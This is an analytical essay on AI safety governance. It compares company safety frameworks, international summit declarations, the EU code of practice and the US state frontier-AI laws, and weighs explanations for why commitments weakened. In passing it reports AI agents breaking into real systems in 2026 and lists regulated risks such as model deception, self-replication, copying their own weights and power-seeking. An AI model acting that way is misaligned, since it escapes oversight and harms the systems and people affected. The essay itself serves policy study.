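Anthropic's 2026 rewrite raises a less obvious conflict with the halt it promised at Seoul. Under its current policy, it could go ahead with a model that poses a high absolute risk if it judged the benefits greater and its board agreed. But the Seoul promise is very hard to break, because the text lets each company decide which risks are intolerable and lets it change its approach if it explains the change publicly. Anthropic could cite both provisions, and it did explain its change at length.

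### Did the declarations make a difference?

The summits clearly influenced when companies published their safety frameworks, but their influence on the content is much harder to find. Google issued its first framework four days before the Seoul summit and its second six days before the Paris summit.

The New Delhi Declaration came too late to have caused Anthropic's rewrite of its safety framework, although the rewrite appeared so soon afterward that it looks like the best example of a company weakening its commitments because governments had. Anthropic had already set goals for the accompanying roadmap by 19 February, before the declaration came out, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year.

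The companies did not cite a summit declaration either. In explaining its 2026 edition, Anthropic mentioned laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI attributed its August controls to the break-in and Astra's abilities. Google's current framework comes closest, with a footnote citing *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the detailed guidance that the UK government published before Bletchley. Google still had a use for that guidance two and a half years later, perhaps because it describes practices that a developer can adopt.

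Other causes fit the individual changes better than the declarations do. The companies themselves cite competition as the reason for their clauses on rivals. Anthropic listed the difficulty of measuring risk among its reasons in both 2024 and 2026. OpenAI widened its monitoring in response to dangerous new capabilities and wrote its second framework in response to coming laws. These reasons come from the companies, which would rather blame science or their rivals than admit to commercial motives, but they match the timing of the changes better than the declarations do.

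Governments and companies may have been reacting to the same pressures. Anthropic blamed a political climate that favoured growth over safety, and that climate also helped to produce the Paris and New Delhi texts. If governments had agreed on thresholds in Paris, as they had planned, Anthropic might also have found it more embarrassing to abandon its own a year later. This can't be settled from documents, but companies do sometimes respond to a public deadline, as they did to the one set in Seoul.

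### Companies ask for binding rules

In 2026 the leaders of these companies began to argue that voluntary promises were not enough. By mid-July, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compares the plans. All three leaders wanted independent testing before release and a single body, led by the United States, to set standards and restrict dangerous models. Anthropic's Amodei proposed the strongest enforcement, through a federal agency that could block a release.

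Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan reports that they wanted the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and legal means of slowing down, and did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Their reason was one Anthropic had also given for dropping its pause: a company that stops alone may lose ground to less careful competitors.

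By November, the proposals were more detailed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements, including independent audits, evaluators working inside companies and "speed limits" on the use of AI to build its successors. One of those limits would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far AI could outstrip human intelligence, and for companies to prove their safeguards before each further step.

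David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot. The objection is fair for audits and resident evaluators, which cost much the same whether a developer has one customer or a million. It is weaker against a waiting period or a power to block releases, which would fall most heavily on the companies with the most advanced models.

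Williams and Freund had made the opposite complaint in March. They wrote that if Anthropic believed only rules for everyone could solve the problem, it should have been lobbying harder for them. Anthropic's later proposals partly answer this criticism. In the meantime, the company had let outside evaluators begin work on its premises, and on 29 September the leading developers signed another voluntary agreement at the White House. VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

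## Expert texts that became law in the European Union and US states

Amodei wanted federal laws. California, New York and Illinois had already passed their own laws on frontier AI, and the European Union had rules for every company that sells advanced models there. Experts and campaigners had first proposed stricter versions of most of these rules, much as scientists had before the summits, but the rules that were adopted have legal force.

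### The EU's code and the law behind it

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has been in force since August 2024. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A systemic risk is roughly one that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could harm society on a large scale. The article is only a few lines long, so a developer cannot tell from it how much testing is enough or who should do it.

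A voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. The European Commission presents its safety chapter as a way for the few companies with the most advanced models to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. A company that does not sign the code has the same duties and must show in some other way that it complies. Even for a company that signs, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

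Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other interested parties, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The Commission's AI Office selected them partly because they had no financial interests in the matter. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. The experts drafted the code through to its final version, whereas at the summits scientists published proposals and officials negotiated a separate text. EU officials still had to judge the code adequate.

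The experts also drew on the summit texts. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) lists the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul commitments among its sources. The experts wanted each company to define a level of risk that would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards", which is almost the wording of the Seoul commitments. The nonbinding summit texts of 2023 and 2024 therefore helped to define how companies could meet a legal duty in 2025.

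### How the code changed between drafts

| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed systemic risks | Six | Five | Four |
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | Only if the model may add risk or the company lacks expertise | Required, with two exceptions |
| Decision to go ahead | Company sets conditions, which may include a cost-benefit analysis | Company justifies its decision | Only if the company finds the risks acceptable |
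| Publication | Framework and model reports, with redactions | Framework, and model reports or similar documents | Summaries, "if and insofar as necessary" |
| Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | "Without undue delay" | First report within 2 to 15 days |

The provision on outside testing weakened and then recovered. The first draft required outside testing before release, though a general clause added "as appropriate". The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) limited the requirement to cases where a company lacked the expertise to test its model itself or could not show that the model was no riskier than those already on sale. The second draft explained this as a compromise between developers, who objected that there were few qualified testers and feared a "de facto pre-approval regime", and other participants, who wanted mandatory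 testing. It also made clear that a company could disagree with its testers and release the model anyway.

The experts recorded what developers and others each asked for, along with their own responses, but did not name the companies that objected. No summit produced a comparable explanation.

Industry lobbied again after the third draft. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, took the developers' side and argued that external testing should be optional. It said that the AI Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing, and that compulsory external testing would use up limited resources without a clear benefit. The legal argument has some weight, because a code that explains a law should not add to its requirements.

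The experts nevertheless made the final requirement firmer than the second draft's. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires independent outside evaluators unless one of two exceptions applies. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the code's process or was on sale before the code came out. Among other conditions, the model must score at most negligibly higher than the older one on relevant tests. A new frontier model would usually not meet this condition. The second exception is for a company that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. The company must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

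Evaluators must also get enough time and access, including access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code gives 20 working days as a reasonable period for most tests. These provisions restore detail from the UK government's pre-Bletchley guidance that the Seoul commitments had left out.

The final code still uses "appropriate" often, but defines it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. The word is less of a hedge than in the summit texts, because the AI Office can object that a company's choice was not suitable.

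### The list of risks and the loss of publicity

The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the automation of AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft included automated AI research under "loss of human oversight". The final list omits discrimination, leaving four risks. Companies must still consider discrimination when they look for further risks, but they no longer have to treat it as a systemic risk from the start.

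The shorter list is at least as strong on severe harm. Its entry on loss of control includes self-replication, deception, resistance to changes in a model's goals and "power-seeking behaviour". The Bletchley and Seoul texts both left out power seeking.

The list of risks survived opposition. The position paper called for removing manipulation on the grounds that it depends more on how a company builds a product than on the model itself. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a comment on the third draft, objected to the choice of risks and argued that companies should focus on more immediate concerns. Manipulation remained on the list, though OpenAI had dropped it from its own framework three months earlier.

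The experts gave up more on publication. Under the first two drafts, companies would have published their frameworks with sensitive parts removed. Under the final code, they publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. That is less than companies promised at Seoul. However, the AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five working days, so a regulator can now see the parts that companies may withhold from the public.

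In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), the experts also dropped all the numerical indicators suggested in the second draft, such as giving outside assessors access to a released model within 30 days of a request. They said that they had sharpened the reporting duties instead. The deadlines for reporting incidents in the final code partly support this claim. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

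### Who signed, and what refusing costs

By 30 July 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had said they would sign the code, while Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. The Commission's list of signatories, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, also includes Cohere and IBM. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

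Two of these signatories, IBM and Mistral AI, promised a safety framework at Seoul but had not published one by December 2025. The code commits them to adopt one if they have a model it covers, but it requires them to publish so little that outsiders may be unable to tell whether they have.

Meta is still bound by Article 55 after its refusal and must satisfy the Commission, whereas the United States has no such obligation after refusing to sign a summit statement. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. For models already on the market in August 2025, enforcement begins in August 2027.

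### California's second attempt

California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as help with a weapon that could cause mass casualties. It would also have required them to be able to shut the model down completely and to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security.

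Newsom then turned to a group of experts, whose final report came out in June 2025. They recommended outside audits and wrote that "transparency and independent risk assessment are essential" to align commercial incentives with the public interest, as quoted in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The legislature kept the transparency recommendation but left out the audits.

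The resulting law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's analysis, calls SB 1047 the stricter version. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report on new models, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state and report critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers. Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature (2025).

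The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk more exactly than any of the summit texts. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through, for example, a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. However, the law does not specify how likely such an incident must be before a developer has to hold a model back, and each developer describes its own thresholds.

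### New York's rewritten law

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, among others, according to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature* (2025). Like SB 1047, the bill prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

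After waiting six months, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a version of New York's RAISE Act that replaced the original text, almost word for word, with California's law, according to people quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators at first found the weakening unacceptable, and the two sides seemed to be at a stalemate, City & State (2025) reported. The legislators then won back part of what they had lost, and Hochul signed the act on 19 December on the understanding that they would amend it. The state senate passed the amendments by 58 votes to 1, and Hochul signed them in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

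| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE Act, earlier bill | RAISE Act, final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, before release | Yes, but not necessarily before release |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
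| Outside audits | Every year | No | Yes, when introduced | No |
| Highest fine | A share of the model's training cost | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes, when introduced | Sources disagree |

IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the final terms on release, deadlines and fines. MultiState says an earlier amendment removed whistleblower protection, but AI Law Wiki lists it as part of the 2026 law.

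In this case it is fairly clear who weakened the text, which is rare. The governor proposed the replacement, and several people saw the document. Her reasons are less clear. Axios wrote at the time that technology companies were lobbying intensely in the states, but copying California also meant that developers would face one set of rules instead of two. Newsom had described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

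New York added an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, that will enforce the law and issue rules, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The power to issue rules could matter more than the size of the fines, because officials may be able to add detail without going back to the legislature. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and The Paypers reported in November 2026 that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue could already register.

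### Illinois brings back the audits

Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California's experts had recommended audits a year earlier, but neither California nor New York had adopted them.

A proposal has fewer chances of adoption at a summit than among American states. When governments at Seoul left out a proposal from the Beijing scientists, no other group of governments was negotiating a text that might have included it. An idea that fails in one state can succeed in another, and because the largest developers operate nationwide, one state may be enough. The audits are still more than a year away, though, and their value will depend on what auditors are allowed to see and what standard they apply.

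### Washington's voluntary tests and the threat to state laws

The federal government has no comparable law and has relied on agreements with companies. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would let it test major new models before and after release. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The agreement that leading developers signed at the White House in September 2026 was also voluntary. These agreements can give government testers real access, but companies can withdraw without breaking the law.

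The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding such laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one in court. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week after the order, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted. Illinois still added a third law seven months later.

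Congress could still override all three. It could replace them with voluntary testing, which would remove the penalties, or copy them into federal law and extend the penalties to every state.

### What the penalty applies to

Under these laws, as under the Seoul commitments, the company writes its own framework, but ignoring it can now lead to a legal penalty. Suppose a developer's framework says outside specialists will test every new model for help with biological weapons, and the developer skips the test to meet a launch date. Under the Seoul commitments, critics could complain. SB 53 makes a developer's failure to follow its own framework a violation in itself, and the state's attorney general can ask a court for a penalty. New York's law also requires developers to "write, implement, publish, and comply with" their plans.

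The American laws make a framework harder to break but not much harder to change. A developer in either state may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Seoul commitments have a similar clause. A company that expects its next model to conflict with its framework can therefore amend the framework first.

The EU code is stricter on this point and requires a framework to be "state-of-the-art". For each of the four listed risks, the framework must define measurable risk levels, including at least one the model has not yet reached. The company must explain why staying within its limits makes the risk acceptable, and it must leave a margin for error. The company still decides what risk is acceptable, but the AI Office can object that the framework is too weak, whereas an American official mostly has to accept the framework as written and check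 whether the company followed it.

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, while California's would be $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of that revenue. A US fine of that size would hurt the company mainly through publicity and the official finding that it had broken its commitments.

### Enforcement so far

Regulators have had little time to use these powers. The best-known American case is California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in. The state's claim that the safeguards were inadequate does not depend on whether OpenAI followed its published framework, so the case may not test SB 53's main mechanism.

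By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, October 2026). On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month into both companies over their agents' break-ins.

These investigations may depend on whether the law covers a model that is still in testing. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption excludes such a model. The code suggests otherwise, because signatories promised to manage risk throughout a model's life, including development, and the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches mentions models that copy their own weights out of storage. But the code is only guidance on how to comply with the AI Act, so the Commission cannot use it to punish conduct that the act exempts. If the lawyers are right,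 the act does not cover the testing in which the July agents did their damage.

The summit texts gave nobody the power to demand answers from a company. The European Commission has that power and is already using it, but it has not yet shown that it will impose a fine.

### Could legal force make promises weaker?

One objection to these laws is that they encourage vague frameworks by punishing companies for breaking their written commitments. It is much harder to break a promise to "consider outside expertise where useful" than a promise of outside testing for every model. This problem is worse in the American laws than in the EU code, because they require a developer to describe how it approaches each subject but set few minimum standards.

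The EU drafting process provides direct evidence that legal duties can discourage frankness. The first draft required a company to send the AI Office the same safety report it used for its own decision. Some participants warned that legal departments might then insist on approving any research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The experts accepted this and removed the requirement.

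The evidence from the frameworks is weaker. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, as the objection predicts. But work on that change had begun before California passed the law, and the change came with new reporting duties, which a company seeking only to reduce its legal exposure would have avoided. Google tightened its framework in April 2026, after SB 53 had taken effect. OpenAI brought manipulation back, but only in its separate framework for regulators. That suggests a company can promise less in a subtler way, by meeting its legal duties in one document and keeping its more ambitious aims in another, where a breach may have no consequences.

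Early laws may also freeze weak standards in place. New York's governor, for example, used California's law to replace a stronger bill. Illinois legislators, however, started from similar rules and added audits. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the safety chapter of the European code as a minimum standard that may shape expectations elsewhere. The AI Office is supposed to review the code regularly, and the code's requirement to follow the state of the art should raise the standard as the leading companies improve. The same requirement could lower the standard if those companies all relaxed their practices together.

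The legislators behind the American laws do not think they have done enough. In September 2026, the sponsors from all three states published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called on frontier developers to agree at once on a framework for slowing down. This would be another voluntary agreement, which the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. The sponsors wrote that coordinated efforts of this kind were probably "the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe. They did not mean the agreement to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

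## Explanations for the weakening, tested against the cases

American state legislators and the experts who drafted the EU code left a partial record of who asked for which change. Diplomats mostly did not, so any explanation of the declarations has to rely on their texts, dates and signatories.

The table applies the six questions to each declaration, counting only passages about severe risks from frontier AI. "Partly" means governments raised the point but postponed it, hedged it or gave an incomplete answer. The second column counts states but not the EU or other organisations.

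| Text | States | Severe harm | Actor | Verb | Threshold | Date | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Seoul Declaration and annex, 2024 | 10 | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Paris Statement, 2025 | 58 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
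| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 86 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20, then 26 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6, then 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |

The New Delhi figure comes from Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), which counted two international organisations separately. The later total of 91 in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* combines countries and organisations. The Call for Control had 26 countries by 25 September, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

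### How far the scores depend on the coder

The Call for Control's rating on severe harm is the most borderline. Leaders described AI systems breaking into real-world systems, which is specific, but they named no weapon or scale of damage. A stricter coder would rate it "partly".

Scoring the actor column takes more judgment. Bletchley gets a "partly" because governments gave developers a special responsibility without saying how much they had to do. The ministers at Seoul took on the thresholds work jointly, with no body in charge, while the leaders promised only to support their own safety institutes. Each request in the Call for Control is clearly addressed to someone, but a coder could reasonably mark the document down because its signatories asked so much of others. The Paris Call sets out separate duties for policy makers and developers.

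Bletchley scores "partly" on its verb, "resolve". The ministers also score "partly", which is generous because their "plan to" is weaker. Only the Paris Call scores "yes", because in it developers commit without hedging to build shutdown mechanisms.

The ministers also get a "partly" for planning to identify thresholds and for hoping to have proposals before the summit in France. The threshold in the Call for Control would trigger a meeting, but nobody has defined it. The last column has no "yes" because none of the texts attaches a consequence to failure. The two autumn texts do call for independent evaluation, and a lenient coder might also credit the Seoul ministers, who recognised their role in promoting it.

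Coders would disagree most about counting only severe risk. A coder who scored every subject would give the 2025 Paris Statement a "yes" for its verb, because governments reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue on AI. The drop between Seoul and Paris would then look smaller. The sequence is not a steady decline under either choice, since the ministers at Seoul went further than governments had at Bletchley and the autumn texts went further than New Delhi. With only seven texts, the table is more useful for ruling out simple explanations than for proving one.

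### The least enthusiastic government

The political scientist Arild Underdal formulated the "law of the least ambitious program" in 1980. He argued that when an agreement needs everyone's consent, collective action will be limited to "measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) sets out the law's three assumptions: decisions require unanimity, states act rationally on the consequences they expect, and each state cares only about its own gains.

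The New Delhi case fits the law best. The head of the American delegation publicly rejected global governance of AI, and the declaration his government endorsed leaves the subject out. His statement is evidence of reluctance that is independent of the text. Without such evidence the law becomes circular, because one can always infer from a weak text that somebody was reluctant.

Bletchley counts against a popular version of the law, in which China's presence makes a strong text impossible. China endorsed a warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, in line with its own stated policy, so it was probably not the least enthusiastic party on that point. The United States and China signed both the Bletchley and New Delhi texts, which treated severe risk in opposite ways, so their presence alone cannot explain either text.

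The 2025 Paris summit is harder to reconcile with the law. The United States reportedly objected to several phrases, but the French hosts kept them all and went ahead without an American signature. Underdal later limited his claim to "pivotal" parties, those whose absence would cause the agreement to fail. Hovi and Sprinz point out that even a superpower is not always pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect without the United States. A declaration needs no minimum number of signatures, so a host can choose to keep a disputed phrase even if it loses a signatory.

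One of the limits that Hovi and Sprinz describe may explain why warnings disappear so easily between summits. Under some rules, unanimity protects an ambitious measure once it exists. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once the Council had imposed them, no single member could get them lifted. Summit declarations lack this protection because each host starts a new text. The Bletchley warning therefore needed new approval every time, and its supporters could not veto its omission.

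The sponsors of the Call for Control recruited willing governments instead of bargaining for consensus among all of them. In *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, says he texted his Canadian counterpart, Mark Carney, and had an answer within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." The governments that joined after publication endorsed a text they could no longer weaken. As the law would suggest, the result was bolder than anything from a summit. But it was bolder mostly in what it asked of companies and of the UN's members as a whole, so leaving out reluctant governments did little to make the signatories promise more themselves.

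### Do more signatories mean a shallower text?

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom define the depth of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. They argue that states mostly keep their treaties because most treaties require little change.

They illustrate the problem with two countries that each charge 100% tariffs. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, so a deeper agreement needs a longer punishment. In their example, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

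Governments face no penalty for breaking the declarations, so if this argument is right, they will promise little beyond what they already intend to do. The network of safety institutes fits, because it linked bodies that several governments had already decided to fund. On the same argument, its success may have been fairly shallow.

In 1998 the same three scholars also argued that organisations which start small tend to become deeper than those which start with many members. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) explains the reasoning with an example of eleven states, ranked from most to least cooperative. If all eleven vote on a common policy, the sixth state's preference wins. If only the five most cooperative states join, the third state's wins, so the policy is stricter.

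Gilligan shows that this result depends on a requirement that every member adopt the same policy. If an agreement can set a different level for each state, as the Montreal Protocol did for ozone-depleting chemicals, a reluctant newcomer does not lower anyone else's contribution. The evidence from trade is mixed. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a statistical study, found that the world trade system increased trade most when it had the fewest members. But Gilligan notes that the system's founders invited states widely in 1947 and did not debate excluding protectionist ones.

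The table appears to support a trade-off between broad support and firm commitments, because the two texts with the most signatories score "no" on every measure. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that New Delhi's breadth was "by design", since its shared resources and playbooks created no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability.

Seoul is evidence against the theory that more signatories lead to a weaker text. The larger group there signed the more specific text, with the same hosts and in the same week. The leaders may have left the details to their ministers, but the theory does not predict that either.

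Gilligan's distinction also fits the company commitments made at Seoul. Each company set its own threshold, so a reluctant company did not weaken a careful company's commitments.

### What the host wanted to discuss

If the host's agenda matters most, the themes of a text should match what the host wanted before negotiations began. They match quite closely in the texts from Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

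The dates are more useful for testing this explanation than any other, because South Korean and French officials set out their themes in advance, the French before the new American administration took office. In RUSI's commentary on an "AI safety winter", Campos and Touzet described France as treating the meeting as AI's version of the UN climate conferences, with about 100 countries and a large programme of side events. A host planning that kind of meeting has reasons to choose subjects on which every delegation has something to say.

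France is also the best evidence that the host's identity does not fully explain the weakening. President Macron hosted both the 2025 summit, whose statement ignored severe risk, and the November 2026 meeting, whose declaration did not. Something other than the host's identity must explain why his priorities changed.

No host has obtained a fixed threshold or a consequence for failure, not even the UK, which cared most about catastrophic risk. Hosts seem to influence the subject of a text more than the strength of its commitments. The next summits will test this further. Switzerland will host in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates is due to be a partner in 2028, according to CEPA. The Emirati foreign minister signed the Call for Control.

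### The change of government in Washington

The promise to monitor companies was gone from the draft Paris statement at least twelve days before Vice President JD Vance's speech, so the speech does not explain its removal. American politics is still a popular explanation for the weak statement, partly because the speech was memorable. The administration may have applied pressure privately, but nobody has produced evidence of it.

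The explanation works better for New Delhi, where the declaration omitted all the terms that Washington had reportedly disliked in Paris. It does not explain the vague Seoul Declaration, which the Biden administration endorsed. Nor does it explain why declarations mentioned severe risk again in autumn 2026, under the same president as at New Delhi. Støre told Zeff and colleagues that, as he heard it, the American president thought only beating China mattered.

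American preferences seem to shape a text when its sponsors want an American signature. The French in 2025 and the Nordic sponsors in 2026 were prepared to do without one. A stronger text without that signature may cover fewer of the leading developers, because most of them are American.

### Where companies had something to lose

If company lobbying were the main cause, the wording should be weakest on the commitments that would burden developers most. The Paris Call, which companies signed, fits this pattern well, because its wording is most hedged on independent evaluation.

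But lobbying does not easily explain the weakest declarations. The New Delhi text contains almost no demands on frontier developers, and its wording alone cannot show whether they lobbied with complete success or had no need to lobby. Even in the EU code, where drafters recorded the lobbying pressure, companies later lost some of the concessions they had won on outside testing.

Companies have also accepted promises that governments avoided, such as the halt in the Seoul commitments. Lobbying may explain particular clauses, especially those that would let outsiders inspect a model, but it does not explain well why a whole summit ignored severe risk.

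### Officials who avoid new obligations

Officials may weaken a sentence even when nobody opposes its purpose, because they worry that critics, or another government in a later negotiation, could quote it as something their own government had accepted. If this explanation is right, most declarations should contain hedges, whoever the host is, and the hedges should be heaviest where governments would have to act.

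The detailed wording fits this explanation well. The Bletchley Declaration ends with a note that "governments" and "countries" include international organisations acting within their legal powers, which is the kind of wording a lawyer adds to keep the EU from promising something it cannot deliver. In the text published by the Australian Government, the ministers at Seoul mentioned the conventions on chemical and biological weapons but added "in accordance with each state's obligations", so that the sentence could not extend those obligations. They recognised a role in promoting outside evaluation only for models "developed in our jurisdictions", which required nothing of most of the 27 countries because they had no frontier developer.

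The same caution would explain why governments reserved their firmest verbs for promises that required little of them, and why the New Delhi text repeats that its initiatives are voluntary.

Few of the seven texts clearly contradict this explanation, but that is partly a weakness, because caution of this kind is nearly constant. It can explain why no declaration has an enforceable threshold, but explaining why references to severe risk disappeared in 2025 and returned in 2026 requires a cause that changed.

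### Alarm after an incident

Public alarm did change. According to CEPA, AI "spooked governments" in 2023, and the first summit followed. The break-in at Hugging Face came two months before the Call for Control. In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, leaders cite no specific events except incidents of that kind, though they also mention warnings from scientists and company executives.

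Earlier warnings, such as Apollo Research's staged tests, had not swayed the organisers of the 2025 Paris summit. Governments seem to respond more to damage outside the laboratory than to test results, although a single incident is weak evidence for a general rule.

The incident is also the most obvious event in the 21 months between Macron's two texts, but not the only one. Models became far more capable over that period, and Macron had been discussing regulation with Carney before the Call for Control appeared, Zeff and colleagues report.

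The Seoul Ministerial Statement described loss of control in more detail than the Bletchley Declaration, but no incident comparable to the break-in had preceded it, so alarm does not explain the added detail. Scientists' work in the intervening months is a likelier reason. The break-in brought the danger back into the declarations, but neither autumn text included a deadline, and governments kept the habits that stop them from setting dates and consequences.

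### A change of subject

eTrade for all's commentary rejects the idea that the Paris summit weakened anything. In that account, turning from speculative long-term risks to jobs, innovation and the public good was "not a step back but a leap forward". France had even called its text a statement and not a declaration, in keeping with a deliberately lower ambition. The commentary also quotes Vance's argument that when large companies ask for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or those companies.

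This reading has considerable merit. A summit on access to AI has a different purpose from one on biological weapons, so it will always score low in a table of severe risks. Work on severe risk also continued elsewhere. The safety institutes kept testing models together, and experts finished the EU code five months after the Paris summit. Campos and Touzet mention an Oxford proposal to run later summits on two tracks, one for frontier risks and one for opportunities among a larger group, which would have made the division official.

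If governments had only changed the subject, one would expect firm promises on the new subjects, but there were few. A more serious objection is that ministers and companies had themselves set Paris as the deadline when they met at Seoul. A host may choose new topics, but leaving out a promise when it falls due is also a failure to follow up. The change of subject therefore explains most of the silence on severe risk at New Delhi, but only part of it at Paris.

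### Two ways of protecting expert findings

The host's choice of subject and officials' caution both affect what happens to a warning once diplomats have it. Scientists can try to protect their findings by either including governments in the drafting or excluding them.

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, scientists write long chapters and a draft Summary for Policymakers. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, by consensus, with the scientists present to make sure that each sentence still agrees with the chapters. Governments accept the underlying report as a whole without negotiating its sentences. A government can therefore get a true statement removed from the summary, though it stays in the chapters, but cannot easily insert a false one.

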